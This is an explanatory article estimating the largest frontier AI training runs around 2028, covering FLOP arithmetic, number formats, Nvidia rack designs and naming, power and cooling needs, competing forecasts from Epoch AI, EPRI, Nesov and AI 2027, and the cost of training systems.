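# Frontier AI training compute around 2028 and the power and cooling limits of very large accelerator racks

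## What sets the size of a training run?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. The model takes in text as tokens (short words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. The training software measures the error, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers train models on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Nvidia makes many of these chips. The largest runs can use a hundred thousand accelerators or more for months.

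The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, which are arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part. These totals are written as powers of ten, so 5e26 FLOP means 5 followed by 26 zeros. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps the main public database of them. Its paper *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* points out that models trained with more compute perform better and can do more. Companies keep paying for larger runs for this reason. How large a run can be around 2028 depends partly on power and cooling. The chips sit in cabinets called racks, and those Nvidia plans for the late 2020s draw hundreds of kilowatts each. Data centers must supply that electricity and remove the heat it produces.

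### The compute equation

Four quantities fix the size of a run:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds of training

A chip's peak FLOP/s is the number of operations per second it could perform if its arithmetic circuits never waited. In practice, they wait for data from memory or other chips, so a training run achieves only a share of the peak, called utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, puts utilisation at around 30 to 50 per cent for large distributed runs.

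A large 2024 cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, has a combined peak of 1e20 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation it performs 4e19 FLOP/s, so a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) comes to about 3.5e26 FLOP. Varying utilisation from 30 to 50 per cent only moves the total between 2.6e26 and 4.3e26 FLOP. For comparison, Epoch AI does the same calculation for ImageGPT, a 2020 image model that took about 2,500 chip-days on an older Nvidia chip, and gets 8.1e21 FLOP. The 2024 run is about 43,000 times as large.

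In the equation, halving the number of chips doubles the days needed to reach the same total. About 27,000 H100s running for a year would match 100,000 running for 100 days, but the model would arrive almost nine months later, and newer chips would be on sale by then. In practice, developers who want a bigger run therefore need more chips or faster ones.

Nvidia's headline figures for peak speed are twice what a training run can use. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) point out in *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, that the H100's advertised 1,979 trillion FLOP/s assumes that half the numbers in certain blocks are zeros, which the chip can skip. They say that nobody uses this feature. Without it, the peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s, rounded to 1e15 in the example. Using the advertised figure would double the estimate of a run's compute.

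There is also a way to reach the total without knowing anything about the hardware. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its guess, so two operations. Working backwards from the error to the corrections costs about twice as much again, four more. That gives the usual rule of thumb:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI prefers this method where a developer has published enough detail, because it requires no assumption about utilisation. Its entry for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, calculated this way, is 3.8e25 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens for 405 billion parameters. The 3.5e26 FLOP of the 2024 cluster could train a one-trillion-parameter model on 58 trillion tokens.

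### Number formats

A chip can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits, in formats called BF16, FP8 and FP4. Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits and less memory traffic, so the same chip performs more operations per second. They are also less precise, since four bits can distinguish only sixteen values.

Number format has a large effect on quoted speeds. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025 that one planned Nvidia rack would deliver 15 exaflops (15e18 FLOP/s) in FP4, for running finished models, and 5 exaflops in FP8, for training them. Comparisons across chip generations are also misleading unless the formats match. Lockwood, who keeps public reference notes on supercomputer hardware, lists 1.2 exaflops in FP8 for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, the Nvidia generation due in 2026. That is about 17e15 FLOP/s per chip, around eight times the H100's roughly 2e15 in FP8. Patel and colleagues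 give Rubin 50e15 FLOP/s in FP4, which makes it look fifty times as fast as an H100.

Number formats complicate comparisons between whole runs too. If the 2024 cluster had trained in FP8 at the same utilisation, its 100 days would have come to about 7e26 FLOP instead of 3.5e26, on identical chips. The model would probably not be quite twice as well trained, since each operation carries less precision, and there is no fixed conversion rate between the formats. Epoch AI's database doesn't try to convert between them and counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

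Utilisation may also fall in shorter formats. The layers that relate each token to the ones before it require exponentials, which the chip's fast multiplication circuits do not speed up. Patel and colleagues report that, on chips of the H100's generation, the exponentials take half as many cycles as the multiplications in BF16 and just as many in FP8. Unless engineers overlap the two steps, much of the time saved by the shorter format is lost to waiting. Runs in FP4 and BF16 therefore cannot be compared by their FLOP totals alone, and a projection for 2028 that does not state its format is uncertain by a factor of two or more, even before accounting for uncertainty about chips.

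### Total and active parameters

The rule of six assumes that every parameter is used for every token, but in many large models most are not. A mixture of experts is a model design with many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Such a model has a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, the ones used for any one token. Sparsity is the total divided by the active count, so a model with 8 trillion total parameters and 1 trillion active ones has 8x sparsity.

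The compute formula includes only active parameters. Suppose a second model also has 8 trillion parameters but 32x sparsity, so 250 billion are active. Trained on the same number of tokens, it needs a quarter of the first model's compute. Readers can therefore infer very little about the size of a training run from a headline parameter count unless they also know the model's sparsity.

The total parameter count still matters for memory because all the experts must stay loaded, since any of them may be needed for the next token. In FP8 a parameter takes one byte, so each of the two 8-trillion-parameter models takes up 8 terabytes, or 4 in FP4. *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2026) explains that high sparsity also makes the chips holding the experts less efficient when they run the model, because each expert receives fewer tokens when there are more to choose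 from.

### Dies, racks and scale-up domains

The word "chip" can mean either a die or a package. A die is a single piece of silicon, and the machines that print its circuits limit how large it can be. According to The Decoder, the compute dies of Rubin Ultra, the planned successor to Rubin, each exceed 800 square millimetres, which is close to that limit. To go further, Nvidia mounts several dies in a package, the unit it sells as a GPU. The H100 has one compute die per package, Blackwell (the generation after it) and Rubin have two, and Rubin Ultra has four in the plans Nvidia has shown. The second die therefore accounts for a factor of two in Rubin's eightfold gain over the H100.

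High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the compute dies and hold the parameters while the model runs. A Rubin package has 288 gigabytes of HBM, and Nvidia announced about 1 terabyte for Rubin Ultra. The 8-terabyte model above would fill 28 Rubin packages with its parameters alone, leaving no room for the working data of a training run or a user's conversation. The model has to be spread over many packages, which must exchange data at every layer as the router sends tokens to experts on different packages.

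How fast packages can exchange data depends on where they are. A scale-up domain is a group of packages connected by links so fast that software can treat the group almost as one processor. Nvidia calls its links NVLink, and the domain on its systems is today usually one rack. In the Vera Rubin rack (Vera is the accompanying general-purpose processor), about 5,000 copper cables connect 72 packages, with a combined bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU* lists the bandwidth out of the same rack as 28.8 terabytes per second, about a ninth as much.

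A training run can span many domains. A run on 100,000 packages, at 72 per rack, takes about 1,400 racks joined by a slower network. The domain limits how large a model can be before the constant traffic between its experts has to use that slower network. This is the main reason rack design has become part of the argument about model size.

### Nvidia's rack names

Nvidia has two rack designs. The current one, Oberon, holds 72 packages, and its planned successor, Kyber, holds 144. Product names don't reliably distinguish them, because the number after "NVL" gives the size of the NVLink domain, and Nvidia changed what it counted and then changed back.

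Nvidia has twice changed what the number in its rack names counts. The 2024 Blackwell rack was called the NVL72 after its 72 packages. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced that the number would count dies from Rubin onwards, as HotHardware reported. The Rubin rack, still an Oberon with 72 packages, became the NVL144, and the Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra, with 144 packages of four dies each, became the NVL576. By January 2026 Nvidia was counting packages again, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* noted that the former NVL144 was now called the NVL72. In March 2026 Nvidia reused the name NVL576 for a system of eight Oberon racks of Rubin Ultra, joined by optical links into one domain of 576 packages.

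| Name | In use | Hardware | Packages | Compute dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell NVL72 | from 2024 | one Oberon rack | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin NVL144 | 2025 | one Oberon rack | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin NVL72 | from 2026 | one Oberon rack | 72 | 144 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 2025 | one Kyber rack | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | from 2026 | one Kyber rack | 144 | 576 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | from 2026 | eight linked Oberon racks | 576 | 2,304 |

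So "NVL144" can mean either rack design, and "NVL576" can mean one rack or eight, depending on the date of the source. The 600 kilowatts that Huang quoted for the NVL576 in 2025 is the draw of a single Kyber rack. The number 1,152 is ambiguous in the same way. In 2025, Patel and colleagues saw signs of a denser Kyber rack with 288 packages, which would have been an NVL1,152 by die count. Nvidia now uses NVL1152 for eight Kyber racks of Feynman, the generation after Rubin.

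The large linked systems may also matter less over the next few years than their names suggest. In March 2026, Patel and colleagues expected the eight-rack NVL576 to ship only in low volume for testing, and thought the plans for NVL1152 were very likely to change.

### IT power and facility power

A press report could give any of three power figures for the same cluster, and the largest is nearly double the smallest. The first is the rated draw of the chips alone. For the 100,000 H100s of the 2024 example, at 700 watts each, that is 70 megawatts. The second is IT power, which is what the computers draw. Epoch AI multiplies the chip figure by 1.82 to cover the rest of the server, because Nvidia's standard eight-chip machine draws 10.2 kilowatts while its chips account for 5.6. That gives about 127 megawatts. The third is facility power, which is what the whole site draws, including cooling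 and electrical losses. Multiplying IT power by 1.08, a typical factor for an efficient site in 2025, gives about 138 megawatts.

### The largest runs so far

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, took 2.1e25 FLOP to train. The estimate is based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of training. Epoch AI gives it as an example of its least certain class, where the 90 per cent range extends by a factor of 31 in either direction, but its list of the largest models rates the same figure as "low-precision", one step above "speculative". Grok-3, released in February 2025 by Elon Musk's company xAI, was the first model in Epoch AI's data above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI puts it at 4.6e26 and rates that estimate as high-precision because xAI and Musk had said a good deal about the hardware and the training time. The figure is close to the result of the 100,000-chip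 example, which is some evidence that the equation and its 40 per cent are about right.

The record after that is thin. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says in a note that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP, roughly 24 times GPT-4. For several leading closed models of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives no estimate beyond a judgement that they probably exceeded 1e25 FLOP. When Epoch AI lacks hardware details, it can sometimes infer compute from test scores. This method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known totals, and Epoch AI does not trust it for models that reason at length before they answer.

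Someone has probably passed 5e26 FLOP by now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s, including what it used for research, training and serving users. If a fifth of that went into one run for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the total would be about 1.2e27 FLOP by the 16-bit count. If a tenth did, the total would be about 6e26 FLOP, barely more than Grok 4's training compute. OpenAI has not said what the share was.

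## How large could the biggest run of 2028 be?

Forecasters estimate the largest run of 2028 by extending the growth of training compute, extending the growth of the electricity that runs draw, or multiplying the number of racks a company might have by the compute per rack. Most of the results lie between 1e28 and 6e28 FLOP, roughly 20 to 120 times Grok 4's training compute, on one to five gigawatts (a gigawatt, GW, is 1,000 megawatts). Differences in number format explain a large part of that spread. The agreement among the forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks because they share some inputs.

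### Extending the compute trend

The simplest projection takes the largest known run and assumes that growth continues at the old rate. The starting point is Grok 4, at about 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025. Epoch AI puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent range of 4 to 6. Over a longer period and for large models of any kind, the rate is a little lower. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that Epoch AI helped the Electric Power Research Institute to write, gives 4.2 times a year since 2018, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. Three years at 4 to 5 times a year gives:

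5e26 × 4³ = 3.2e28 FLOP

5e26 × 5³ = 6.3e28 FLOP

Growth of 3.6 times a year, the low end of the two ranges, gives 2.3e28, and growth of 6 times a year, the high end, gives 1.1e29. The results are this far apart because the difference in annual rates compounds over three years.

The reason to use such a crude method is that the growth rate held while the field moved from image recognition to language models. It also held while the compute needed to get the same results fell by about two-thirds each year, which might have led companies to spend less. EPRI and Epoch AI treat continued growth as their best guess for this decade, though they expect it to slow, almost certainly by the 2030s.

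The largest training runs seem to have fallen behind the trend in the year after Grok 4. A run on the trend would have reached 2e27 to 2.5e27 FLOP by mid-2026, but no company has disclosed one, and outside estimates are about half that. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3e27 FLOP for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Mythos 5, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026). He assumes that a developer had 300 megawatts of chips in late 2025 and ran them for three months in FP8 at 40 per cent utilisation. A discussion under *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at about 1e27 FLOP, but that estimate starts from the same 300 megawatts, so it isn't an independent check.

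OpenAI also broke the pattern in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, market pressure probably led OpenAI to release GPT-5 without taking the time for a larger run. Epoch AI expected it to return to bigger runs once it had learned how to scale up post-training, the later stage in which a model learns from practising tasks. If the trend resumes from Nesov's 1.3e27 FLOP in mid-2026, growth of 4 to 5 times a year would bring the largest run to between 2.1e28 and 3.3e28 FLOP in mid-2028, about half the original projection.

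The trend also doesn't adjust for number format, so a developer can move up the curve by switching from BF16 to FP8 without buying any chips. On older Nvidia chips, the switch doubles measured compute, equal to half a year of growth at 4 times a year. On Rubin, it multiplies measured compute by 4.4, equal to about a year of growth. Measured compute could therefore stay on trend to 2028 while hardware growth slows.

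### Extending the power trend

EPRI, a research body for the electricity industry, studied with Epoch AI how much power a single training run might need. Their paper uses the peak power of the whole site, including cooling. GPT-4's cluster drew 22 megawatts, and Colossus, the Memphis data center where xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4, had a capacity of about 150 megawatts. Since 2018, the peak power of the largest runs has grown by a factor of 2.2 each year.

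That is much slower than compute. Newer chips do more work per watt, and developers have let runs last longer, so they need fewer chips at once. EPRI and Epoch AI express this as a division:

growth in power = growth in compute ÷ (growth in run length × growth in energy efficiency)

With round figures for the past, 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) gives 2.27, close to the growth they measured directly.

To project power to 2030, they keep compute growing at 4.2 times a year but assume that energy efficiency improves by 33 to 52 per cent a year. The lower figure is the average of two estimates of past progress in chips, 26 and 40 per cent. The higher figure adds one extra doubling, spread over five years, for the move to 8-bit training. They assume run length grows by only 10 to 20 per cent a year, well below its past rate, because runs already take about 100 days and competitors are releasing models every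 few months. They then draw random combinations of the three rates. The central estimate is that power grows 2.6 times a year, and 80 per cent of the draws fall between 2.2 and 2.9. A hand calculation gives a similar range. The highest rates for efficiency and run length give 4.2 ÷ (1.20 × 1.52), or 2.3, and the lowest give 4.2 ÷ (1.10 × 1.33), or 2.9.

If the largest run drew 100 MW in early 2025, the largest in early 2028 would therefore draw 1.1 to 2.4 GW. If Colossus's 150 MW is the better starting point, the range is 1.6 to 3.7 GW. The paper's own rounded figures are 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

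This forecast assumes the compute trend and calculates the electricity needed, so it supports the trend less than it might seem to. If compute only triples each year and the other two rates take middle values, power grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year, rising from 100 megawatts to about 600 by early 2028.

The upper half of the range also depends on a guess about what developers will do if runs stop getting much longer. They could buy more chips to stay on the compute trend or accept smaller runs, and the forecast mostly assumes they will buy the chips. EPRI and Epoch AI acknowledge that this is debatable, and they also publish a simple extension of the historical growth rate of 2.2 times a year. That extension seems the safer guide for 2028, especially because Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

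The forecast's most important limitation is that it projects demand for power without modeling whether anyone can supply it. Epoch AI warns in its summary of the work that growth on this scale may not be feasible by 2030, especially at the upper end, and according to the paper, it is doubtful that 10 GW runs will be possible by then. Growth so far roughly matches the forecast. At the forecast rates, 100 to 150 MW would grow to between 190 and 360 MW in ten months, and Nesov estimates 300 MW for late 2025.

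### Counting racks

Counting hardware avoids trends altogether, at the cost of assumptions about equipment that may not exist yet. In 2025 Nesov estimated that a Kyber rack of Rubin Ultra would perform 1.6e18 FLOP/s in BF16, and he took Nvidia's figure of 600 kilowatts for its power draw. For a 2 GW training system that runs for four months (120 days, or 1.04e7 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, the steps are:

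2 GW ÷ 600 kW = 3,333 racks

3,333 racks × 1.6e18 FLOP/s = 5.3e21 FLOP/s

5.3e21 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 1.04e7 seconds = 2.2e28 FLOP

Training compute is proportional to power, so 5 GW yields about 5.5e28 FLOP. A run of 2e29 FLOP, ten thousand times the compute used for GPT-4, would need about 30,000 racks drawing 18 GW.

Nvidia has since delayed Kyber, so a run that finishes in mid-2028 will mostly have to use Oberon racks with Rubin or older Blackwell packages. Nvidia now lists the 72-package Rubin rack at 0.288e18 FLOP/s in BF16, 1.26e18 in FP8 and 2.52e18 for training in FP4, all without skipping zeros. SemiAnalysis likewise puts Rubin's FP8 speed at about 3.5 times Blackwell's. Nesov assumes 225 kilowatts per Rubin rack. The server maker 2CRSi gives roughly 190 to 230 or more in *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*, so his figure is towards the high end but reasonable.

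The table below repeats the calculation with these racks, still for four months at 40 per cent. The Blackwell row uses 160 kilowatts per rack, the middle of Nesov's range.

| Rack | Format | FLOP/s per rack | Run on 2 GW | Run on 5 GW | Power for 2e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyber, as estimated in 2025 | BF16 | 1.6e18 | 2.2e28 | 5.5e28 | 18 GW |
| Rubin Oberon | BF16 | 0.288e18 | 1.1e28 | 2.7e28 | 38 GW |
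| Rubin Oberon | FP8 | 1.26e18 | 4.6e28 | 1.2e29 | 9 GW |
| Rubin Oberon | FP4 | 2.52e18 | 9.3e28 | 2.3e29 | 4 GW |
| Blackwell Oberon | FP8 | 0.36e18 | 1.9e28 | 4.7e28 | 21 GW |

A gigawatt of Rubin racks delivers about half the BF16 compute that Nesov expected from a gigawatt of Kyber racks. Each Rubin die performs 2e15 FLOP/s and uses about 1.6 kW of rack power. Nesov had assumed 2.8e15 FLOP/s for each Rubin Ultra die, and a 600 kW Kyber rack would have used 1.04 kW per die. Kyber would probably have had part of this shortfall too. If Rubin Ultra's dies are no faster than Rubin's, 2 GW of Kyber racks would yield 1.6e28 FLOP in BF16.

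In FP8, however, the Rubin racks are twice as fast as Nesov expected. Rubin is 4.4 times as fast in FP8 as in BF16, whereas earlier chips were only twice as fast. Nesov infers from this that even the largest models will now train in FP8. This is plausible, since Nvidia is unlikely to design its main product around a format its biggest customers avoid, but the direct evidence is weaker. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch AI reported that DeepSeek and Nvidia had trained models at least partly in 8 bits, while most recent models had used 16. Four-bit training would be faster still on paper, but there is much less reason to assume that a frontier model will use it in 2028.

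The table includes only the racks' power. Nesov allows up to 10 per cent more for networking, and cooling and electrical losses add about 8 per cent at an efficient site, so a 2 GW site can power only about 1.7 GW of racks. An FP8 run on Rubin at that site would come to 3.9e28 FLOP. Nvidia plans for 40,000 Rubin packages at a 100-megawatt site, using a configuration it calls MaxLPS. That is 2.5 kilowatts per package, compared with 3.7 under the assumptions above, and would raise the 2 GW site's total to 5.8e28 FLOP. Because Nvidia sells the racks, this estimate is best treated as a ceiling.

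To keep up with the compute trend, a run of 3.2e28 to 6.3e28 FLOP would need a site of 1.6 to 3.2 GW if trained in FP8 on Rubin. That overlaps with the power forecast of 1.1 to 2.4 GW. In BF16 on the same hardware, the run would need 7 to 14 GW, far above any of these projections for a single run in 2028. If all the racks are Blackwell, even FP8 would require 4 to 8 GW. The trend can therefore plausibly continue to mid-2028 if developers train in 8 bits and can spare their newest racks for training.

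### Why Nesov cut 5 GW to 2 GW

Nesov originally estimated 5 GW for 2028 by extending his own trend for the power used by the largest training systems. These systems used about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips and 22 MW in 2022, and 100,000 H100s and 150 MW in 2024. He expected 400,000 Blackwell packages and 900 MW in 2026. Power was growing about sixfold every two years, which would bring it to a little over 5 GW in 2028.

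In 2025, Nesov lowered his estimate. In a comment on *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, he put the largest training systems of 2028 at 2 GW and moved the 5 GW systems to 2029–2031. OpenAI and its partners had by then announced data centers totalling about 7 GW over three years, at a cost of over $400 billion, which Nesov took as a soft upper limit on what they would build. Most of that capacity would go to serving users and to smaller experiments, and it would be spread over several sites, leaving too little for a single 5 GW training system. He also argued that a developer planning a much larger run would want one very large site, because a single site leaves it free to try unusual training methods. Since nobody seemed to be planning a site on that scale, he concluded that such a run probably wasn't planned either.

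This argument is weakest in assuming that a run has to stay on one site. EPRI and Epoch AI note that Google has already trained its Gemini models across data centers in more than one metropolitan area. The sites have to combine their corrections to the model after every batch of text, which takes a lot of bandwidth. Nesov worked through a 2 GW example in which this meant moving 80 terabytes in 2.7 seconds, or 240 terabits per second. That would take 4 to 8 pairs of optical fibres in the best case, and perhaps 70 if the corrections need more precision. Long-distance cables contain hundreds of pairs, so he considered it feasible in principle, but he thought a company without an existing network of data centers might struggle to arrange it at short notice.

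Nesov has since raised his estimate again, though not to 5 GW. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* he gives a 2028 model 3 GW. He starts from the total compute that a leading AI company controls, which he puts at 1 to 2 GW at the end of 2025, 3 to 4 GW a year later and 10 GW at the end of 2027. He then assigns somewhat under a third of the 10 GW to the largest run. He assumes Blackwell chips, at about 830,000 dies per gigawatt, and three months (7.9e6 seconds) in FP8:

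3 × 830,000 dies × 2.5e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9e6 seconds = 2e28 FLOP

This is close to the 2.2e28 FLOP of the 2025 calculation, but the totals are not equivalent because one is in FP8 and the other in BF16. With Rubin racks instead, the same 3 GW over the same three months would yield about 4.8e28 FLOP. Nesov assumes Rubin only for the 2029 model, which he puts at 8e28 FLOP on 5 GW.

The total of 10 GW and the share that goes to training are the least certain numbers in this estimate. Nesov told a reader that he had interpolated the 3 to 4 GW for the end of 2026 from several less specific clues. The sites may also be ready too late for a run that ends in mid-2028. Epoch AI expected no data center to be meaningfully larger than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, according to a newsletter reposted under the title *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. It expected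 the largest sites to return to trend in late 2027 or early 2028.

### Two earlier forecasts, checked against 2026

In 2024 Epoch AI asked in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* whether growth of 4 times a year could last until the end of the decade. It concluded that a run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, and it left open whether anyone would pay for one. It estimated the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow:

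| Limit | Largest run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1 to 5 GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across several US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chip manufacturing | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Delays in passing signals through the model | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

The study expected power to be the first limit reached. It estimated the power needed for a run on the trend by scaling up from Llama 3.1-405B, which used 16,000 H100s drawing 27 MW, or 1,700 watts each with all overheads. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times as large. The study expected chips to become 4 times as efficient by 2030, FP8 to double that efficiency, and runs to last 3 times as long, which together reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 GW.

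Epoch AI's efficiency forecast has held up well, partly by luck, because two errors offset each other. The forecast was an eightfold gain on the H100 in BF16, which is 4.7e12 FLOP/s per watt with overheads included. A Rubin rack in FP8, with networking and cooling added, comes to the same figure several years ahead of schedule. Measured in BF16, however, Rubin is only 1.8 times as efficient as the H100, where Epoch AI expected a factor of 4. The change of format supplies a further factor of 4.4, where Epoch AI expected 2.

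The study's growth line has been slightly too low. It starts from Llama 3.1-405B, at 4e25 FLOP, which larger runs soon overtook. Growth of 4 times a year from there gives only 1.6e26 FLOP in mid-2025, a third of Grok 4's compute, and 6.4e26 in mid-2026, about half of Nesov's estimate. Extended to mid-2028, the line reaches 1e28. Epoch AI has also raised its forecast of AI data center capacity in the United States by 2030, from about 30 GW in the study to more than 50 GW a year later in its paper with EPRI. In the study, it thought one company might use 26 per cent of this capacity for a single run, which is 8 GW under the first forecast and 13 GW under the second.

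The other forecast is from *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how many chips its training runs would use by multiplying the world's stock of AI chips, in H100 equivalents, by the leading company's share and the fraction of that share used for training. For a model in training from July 2025 to February 2026, he assumed 18 million H100 equivalents, a 9 per cent share and 40 per cent for training. That gives about 650,000 H100 equivalents, which would perform 4e27 FLOP in 16-bit numbers over eight months at 30 per cent utilisation. He forecast that the next model would reach 2e28 FLOP by March 2027 and that further training would add another 2e28 by December 2027, when the company would draw about 10 GW in total.

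Dean's estimate of the leading company's resources was close to Epoch AI's later one. Nine per cent of a world stock of 18 million H100 equivalents is 1.6 million, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Dean's errors may have cancelled, because on one of the assumptions Epoch AI tested, the world stock could have been as low as 12 million, which would make OpenAI's share higher. Nesov's figure of 10 GW for the end of 2027 also matches Dean's. Both were too optimistic about the chips. Dean expected a Rubin package to deliver 6e15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, but Nvidia now lists 4e15.

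The forecast failed on the largest run. Dean's 4e27 FLOP for February 2026 is three times Nesov's 1.3e27 for the models of 2026, and Nesov's total is in FP8. Dean's figure includes post-training, which he expected to take half the training compute in 2025, and Nesov's does not. Without post-training, Dean's figure is still about 1.5 times Nesov's, or about 3 times after adjusting for the number format. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* makes a similar judgement, that compute growth is mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest run. The group's best guess was that no company had exceeded GPT-4.5's training compute, though it stressed that its uncertainty was extremely wide. In the LessWrong version, the group also expects growth in training compute to slow.

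Companies acquired about as much compute as Dean forecast but put less of it into one run than forecast. A projection for 2028 could be wrong for the same reason if it estimates the size of a company's largest model directly from the company's gigawatts.

### The projections together

The best-supported range for the biggest run in mid-2028 is about 2e28 to 5e28 FLOP in FP8, on 2 to 3 GW. The lower end is for Blackwell racks and the upper end for Rubin. Developers who stay with BF16 would reach only about 1e28 FLOP on 2 GW of Rubin racks. A run of 1e29 FLOP would need either more than 4 GW of Rubin racks for four months in FP8 or a successful move to FP4. In the table, power figures marked "site" include cooling and losses, while those marked "racks" exclude them.

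| Projection | Date | FLOP | Format | Power | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trend from Grok 4 | mid-2028 | 3e28 to 6e28 | 8-bit and 16-bit counted alike | 1.6 to 3.2 GW (site) if FP8 on Rubin | Growth of 4 to 5 times a year |
| Compute trend from Nesov's 2026 estimate | mid-2028 | 2e28 to 3e28 | FP8 | 1.1 to 1.7 GW (site) if on Rubin | The same growth from 1.3e27 |
| EPRI and Epoch AI, power trend | early 2028 | 2e28 to 5e28 if FP8 on Rubin | Partial move to 8-bit | 1.1 to 2.4 GW (site) | Growth of 2.2 to 2.9 times a year from 100 MW; no supply limits |
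| EPRI and Epoch AI, power trend | 2030 | Not converted | Partial move to 8-bit | 4 to 16 GW (site) | As above |
| Kyber count with Nesov's 2025 figures | 2028 | 2.2e28 or 5.5e28 | BF16 | 2 or 5 GW (racks) | 600 kW per rack; four months at 40% |
| Rubin Oberon count | 2028 | 1.1e28 or 4.6e28 | BF16 or FP8 | 2 GW (racks) | 225 kW per rack; four months at 40% |
| Nesov, 2026 | 2028 | 2e28 | FP8 | 3 GW (racks and networking) | Blackwell; three months at 40% |
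| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2030 | 2e29 | FP8 | 6 GW (site) | 4 times a year; efficiency up eightfold; runs three times as long |
| Dean, 2025 | March 2027 | 2e28 | 16-bit | Not given for the run | 14% of world compute, 36% of it for training |
| Dean, 2025 | December 2027 | 4e28 | 16-bit | 10 GW (whole company) | Further training of the same model |

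## Will money, time or chips slow the growth first?

Even if every rack and site is ready on schedule, growth could slow because companies cannot pay for larger systems, projects take too long, or the world does not make enough chips. A training run of 2 to 3 GW in 2028 probably fits within all three limits. After that, chip supply seems most likely to slow growth first, starting around 2029. How soon money also becomes a limit depends mostly on whether AI revenue keeps doubling each year.

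### What a training system costs

Nesov estimated that the 5 GW training system he once expected for 2028 would cost $200 billion: about $140 billion for computing hardware and $60 billion for buildings, power and cooling. He derives the hardware figure in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) by extending past costs. The 100,000-H100 systems of 2024 cost $4 billion to $5 billion. For 2026 he uses OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, with 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell packages in racks that cost about $4 million each:

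400,000 ÷ 72 × $4 million = $22 billion

500,000 ÷ 72 × $4 million = $28 billion

The cost of the largest system therefore rose about 2.35 times a year. Two more years at that rate give:

$25 billion × 2.35² = $138 billion

The $60 billion is a rougher guess. Nesov extrapolated it from the roughly $15 billion cost of the buildings and power equipment at Abilene. If those costs scale with power, 5 GW would cost about $70 billion. If they scale with floor area, it would cost only $30 billion, because he expected 600-kilowatt Kyber racks to fit five times the power into about twice Abilene's floor area. Kyber's delay removes some of that saving, so the true figure is probably closer to $70 billion.

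Other estimates are similar. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical 1 GW data center with Blackwell racks needs $38 billion up front. That gigawatt covers only IT power, and the whole site would draw about 1.14 GW, so 5 GW of facility power would cost about $167 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, cost about $35 billion for 1.1 GW, nearly the same rate. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, according to the technology news site The Information. At that rate, 5 GW would cost $250 billion.

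AI companies mostly rent this equipment, so they don't need the whole sum at once. Nesov thinks a year's use costs about a third of the hardware price, or $45 billion for the 5 GW system. Epoch AI's cost model spreads the purchase over the equipment's life and adds electricity, staff and taxes. Its estimate is $8.5 billion a year per gigawatt, or about $13 billion if the chips last only three years. A 2 to 3 GW system would therefore cost between $17 billion and $39 billion a year, before the owner's profit. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for the year. Either could pay for a system of that size today if it were willing to cut back on serving its users.

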